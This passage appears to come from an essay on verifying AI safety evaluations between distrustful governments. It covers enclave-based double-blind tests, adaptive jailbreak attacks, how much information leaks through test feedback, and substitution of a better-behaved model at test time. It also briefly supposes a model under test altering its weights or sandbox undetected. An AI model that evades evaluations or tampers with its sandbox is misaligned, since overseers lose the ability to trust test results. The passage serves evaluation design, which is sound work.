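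An enclave that counts failures needs a grader to decide which answers are failures. *Auditor in a box* describes putting an AI model inside an enclave as an auditor between two parties that distrust each other. The model is open-weight, so each party can study an identical copy beforehand. Studying the copy would help both governments trust the model as a grader, but it would also let the host practise until it found dangerous answers that the grader passed. The rival could look for harmless answers that the grader failed. The design assumes that the hardware is sound and that the model judges familiar kinds of material faithfully, but a hostile state would search for unfamiliar kinds.

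An enclave should probably run the attacks and do the first grading, with a human panel settling only the disputed cases. The panel would then see a handful of answers instead of thousands.

Enclaves could also make white-box tests easier for a host to accept. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, used an enclave to record the internal activity of GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters. The work took about a third longer than it would have outside the enclave, mostly because the recording tool made the main processor and the graphics chips exchange many more encrypted messages. An enclave slows ordinary use of a model by only 5 to 7%. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, sells the enclave service. The demonstration put no secrets at risk because the weights were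 already public. With a secret model, the recordings would have to stay inside the enclave, since they might help a rival reconstruct the model.

### The double-blind pilots

People had discussed such tests for years before anyone tried one on a secret model. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 rehearsal by Anthropic, Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a public model from 2019, as a stand-in for its own models, and the institute supplied five rows of a biology dataset. Approving and running the test took 28 minutes, of which computation took about one. The tester could see the model's whole architecture, which a company would normally hide. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, 2025) proposed using enclaves to make safety benchmark results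 verifiable.

On August 27, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first double-blind evaluation with real secrets on both sides. Google DeepMind had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a closed model that is small by Google's standards, without showing them the weights or seeing their prompts.

Two organisations tested it in turn. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts that MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, had kept in reserve from its AILuminate safety benchmark. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore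 in particular.

The AVERI test ran on one Nvidia H100 graphics chip and an Intel processor in Google's cloud. Google sent the weights into the enclave, the evaluators sent their prompts, and OpenMined's software, PySyft, handled the approvals. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, either party can set up and pay for the enclave, and whoever does so gains only the power to switch it off. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google saw neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

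Hiding the prompts matters even when the two states are friendly. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked benchmark questions.

The AVERI test came fairly close to rival-designed, neutral-run testing, because one organisation supplied the attacks and another ran them, but none of the participants were rivals. AVERI's staff decrypted the prompts and the model's answers and graded them by hand, so the enclave hid the model from AVERI but did not limit what AVERI learned from the answers. A rival's experts in AVERI's position would have seen as much as in an ordinary black-box test.

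Trask and colleagues published no safety scores. Their result is that the procedure worked, and they are candid about where it fell short:

- Google could not rewrite all the software that runs the model using only open-source parts, so AVERI had to accept some code that it could neither inspect nor check against the approved list.
- The enclave's operating system is open source, but outsiders cannot rebuild it and get an identical copy, because each build includes a private signing key. They therefore cannot fully confirm for themselves which software is running.
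- Google's own services signed and verified the report of what the enclave was running. The company under test therefore helped to vouch for the test.

AVERI could reasonably accept these terms from Google, but Beijing could not. The last point is the most serious for rivals because it undermines the independent checking that an enclave should make possible.

The pilot also used a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues name clusters of enclaves as their next goal. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing, and both would presumably take two governments even longer.

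### Attackers who cannot see the answers

A good attacker chooses each question based on the model's previous answers. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen but offers to discuss vaccine production, the attacker asks about vaccines and steers back to the pathogen from there. An attacker who must seal every question in advance has to guess how the model will respond.

The first version of AILuminate did not try to run a rival's attacks. MLCommons says that it covers only single questions and single answers, so it leaves out hazards that develop over a conversation. When MLCommons compared 39 models' ordinary safety ratings with their scores under jailbreak attacks, every model did worse under attack. This gap alone is not an argument against sealing the test set, because a sealed set can include jailbreaks. Stronger evidence against sealing came in 2025, when researchers found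 that testers who adapted their attacks could beat defences that had passed fixed tests.

We don't know how much sealing the attacks would lower a rival's detection rate, but the worked example shows how much a drop could matter. In that example, a clean report from a rival that catches 80% of flaws leaves an 8% chance of a flaw. If sealing the attacks cut the detection rate to 60%, that chance would rise to 15%, still slightly better than the 18% left by a neutral team that writes its own attacks and catches half the flaws. If the rate fell below 50%, the rival's attacks would catch fewer flaws than the neutral team's own.

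Sealing matters most for unreleased models. If a model is already on sale and the rival's experts can get an account, they can attack it as adaptively as they like.

### How much feedback can a host afford?

The rival could adapt its attacks if it were allowed to learn something between them, but any information that helps it adapt may also reveal a secret. Information theory sets an upper limit on how much that information can reveal.

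A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the neutral releases a pass or a fail for each of 1,000 attacks, the rival learns at most 1,000 bits. If it releases only the share of attacks that worked, rounded to a whole percent, the rival learns at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits, because there are 101 possible results, from 0% to 100%.

The rival would usually learn less than the maximum. If each attack had an independent 1% chance of working, the 1,000 separate results would carry only about 81 bits on average, because the rival could predict most of them.

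Nobody could steal a large model this way. A model with 100 billion parameters of eight bits each takes up 800 billion bits, so leaking it at 1,000 bits per test would take 800 million tests. Small secrets are more vulnerable. Encryption keys are often 256 bits long, so if the rival's software could somehow reach them, 1,000 pass-or-fail results could leak almost four. If each test reported only a whole-percent score, leaking one key would take at least 39 tests. A single bit could also matter a great deal if it showed, for example, whether the host had trained the model on military data.

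Reporting too little detail can make the test useless. If the agent misused the password in four of 1,000 runs, its failure rate would be four times what its developer claimed, but would round to 0%. Reporting the exact number of failures would reveal the problem while disclosing at most 10 bits of information from the host.

Several rounds with limited feedback could recover much of what is lost by sealing the attacks. For example, suppose the rival has 20 kinds of attack and the agent is vulnerable to only one, which works 1% of the time. A sealed set with 50 attempts of each kind would expose the weakness about 40% of the time. The rival could instead make 25 attempts of each kind, learn only which kind came closest to working, and spend its remaining 500 attempts on that kind. If the feedback were correct, the rival would almost certainly find the weakness. If it were correct only half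 the time, the chance would still be about 61%. The host would reveal about 4.3 bits of information by naming one of the 20 kinds.

Five such hints would reveal under 22 bits, but that is enough to distinguish 3.2 million possibilities, and the rival chooses each new batch of attacks after seeing the previous hint. The neutral would have to screen every batch, and the host would have to leave its model unchanged until the last round.

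The other remedy is to put the attacker inside the enclave. The rival would send an AI program instead of a list of prompts. The program would read each answer and write the next attack, and only the final count would leave the enclave. The program could adapt any number of times without increasing the number of bits released.

| What the neutral releases | Can the attacks adapt? | Most the rival can learn |
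|---|---|---|
| Success rate of a sealed set, to a whole percent | No | Under 7 bits |
| Number of failures in 1,000 runs of a sealed set | No | Under 10 bits |
| The same number, from an automated attacker in the enclave | After every answer | Under 10 bits |
| Five hints naming one of 20 kinds of attack, then the number of failures in 1,000 runs | Between rounds | Under 32 bits |
| Pass or fail for each of 1,000 sealed attacks | No | 1,000 bits |
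| The full text of 1,000 answers of about 350 words | Only if the rival sees each answer before its next attack | Roughly 2 million bits |

The last row uses a rough estimate of one bit per letter of English. All the figures assume that no other information reaches the rival. If the rival could see how long each run took or how much electricity the machine used, it would learn more.

The automated attacker has practical problems, though in theory it is clearly the best option. The enclave would have to hold two large models, and the attacker might be worse at the job than the people who built it. It could search only in the ways its makers had thought of, like the automated tester in the auditing games that concentrated on sabotage. The host would also have to admit a hostile program that it could not fully read. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model under test altered its weights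 or its sandbox, the enclave's fingerprint would stop matching and the test would halt. But they also say that the enclave takes fingerprints as the software loads, so it might well miss a later change.

Until such attackers improve, a few rounds with one hint each seem like a reasonable compromise. The rival's human experts could do most of the thinking, and the host could calculate in advance how much it would give up.

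### Would the rival send its best attacks?

If a human neutral runs the attacks, the rival has to show them to that person, which may reveal what the rival knows about weapons. If the attacks run in an enclave, nobody else needs to read them, but a program has to screen them, and a clever rival might get a secret-stealing prompt past it. The host therefore has to rely more on the limit on bits when the rival hides more.

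The neutral could promise to destroy every attack that failed. Successful attacks are harder to handle, because the host needs them to repair the model and the rival may want to keep them for its own use. An agreement could give the host only a description of the weakness and let it find its own examples. This would slow repairs, but the rival would have less reason to send second-rate attacks.

The neutral could also run the sealed set of attacks on a public model with known weaknesses. The rival could repeat the run to check that the neutral had carried it out properly, and other governments could see whether the attacks were any good. But this would not expose a rival that had sent decent attacks and held back its best one.

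Secrecy also hinders honest testers. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who realised, after reading an early audit by METR's predecessor, that they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known the auditors' methods. In a sealed test, the developer's engineers cannot give such help.

### Whose chips?

An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the company running the computers colludes with the company that made the chips. In the pilot, Google ran the computers and owned the model, while Intel and Nvidia made the chips. Singapore might consider collusion among them unlikely, but Beijing would assume that Washington could order it.

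With American-made chips, China would mainly worry about a false result and about its attacks leaking if the host were American. If China were the host, it would worry that the chips had a hidden way to copy its weights. With Chinese-made chips, the United States would have these worries instead.

Running each test twice, on American and on Chinese chips, would make a false result much harder to produce, because an attacker would have to compromise both machines. It would also make theft easier, because a thief would need to compromise only one. If each machine had an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that both were would be 0.25%, and the chance that at least one was would be nearly 10%.

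Even without a conspiracy, enclaves have flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a review of WhatsApp's system for processing users' messages with AI in enclaves, which uses AMD and Nvidia technology. The security firm found 28 problems, including eight serious ones that might have let attackers bypass the privacy protections. One lesson was never to trust data that the enclave's fingerprint does not cover. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, has ample money and a strong motive to get this right, so a test system that two mutually suspicious governments built in a hurry would probably have similar flaws.

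Like MIRI, Harack doubts that current technology could withstand a determined attack by a great power, but thinks enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models. Harack and colleagues add that Nvidia did not intend the protection on its Hopper chips, which include the H100, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

Harack proposes a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Guards from both countries could watch the machines, and the building could have no outside network connection, with the result carried out on a sheet of paper. A hidden weakness in a chip would be much less useful because stolen data would have no easy way out. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could make verification politically workable at a few key data centres in about a year. A more robust system covering more computers would take one to three years of intense effort.

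Other methods rely less on any one manufacturer's chips. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May, lists several. In recomputation, for example, a second machine repeats part of a recorded calculation to check whether the results agree. Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data behind it. Bucknall and colleagues found that the proposals to use these proofs in AI audits protected the model but let its owner see the whole test, which would defeat the purpose of sealed attacks.

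### Is it the same model?

The fingerprint in the second step shows that the host did not change the model between committing to it and the test, but not that the host committed to the right model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars recognised an official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel and cut their emissions during it. An AI developer would not need to detect the test, because it knows when the test is and could submit a better-behaved model.

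The remedy is to check the fingerprint again after release. The servers that deliver the model to customers could run it in enclaves that report the fingerprint of whatever model is loaded. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an arbitrary version number could identify a model without disclosing anything about it. For a civilian product, the neutral could also send the public version some of the test prompts and compare its answers with those in the sealed log. This comparison would catch a crude substitution more reliably than a subtle one, and would expose the prompts to the host.

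A fingerprint mismatch could have an innocent cause. Developers often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint even if the behaviour hardly changes. They also update filters and standing instructions. The agreement would have to define which changes require a new test. The neutral would never finish testing if every small change required one, but if only new weights did, the host could pass the test with strict filters and remove them the following week.
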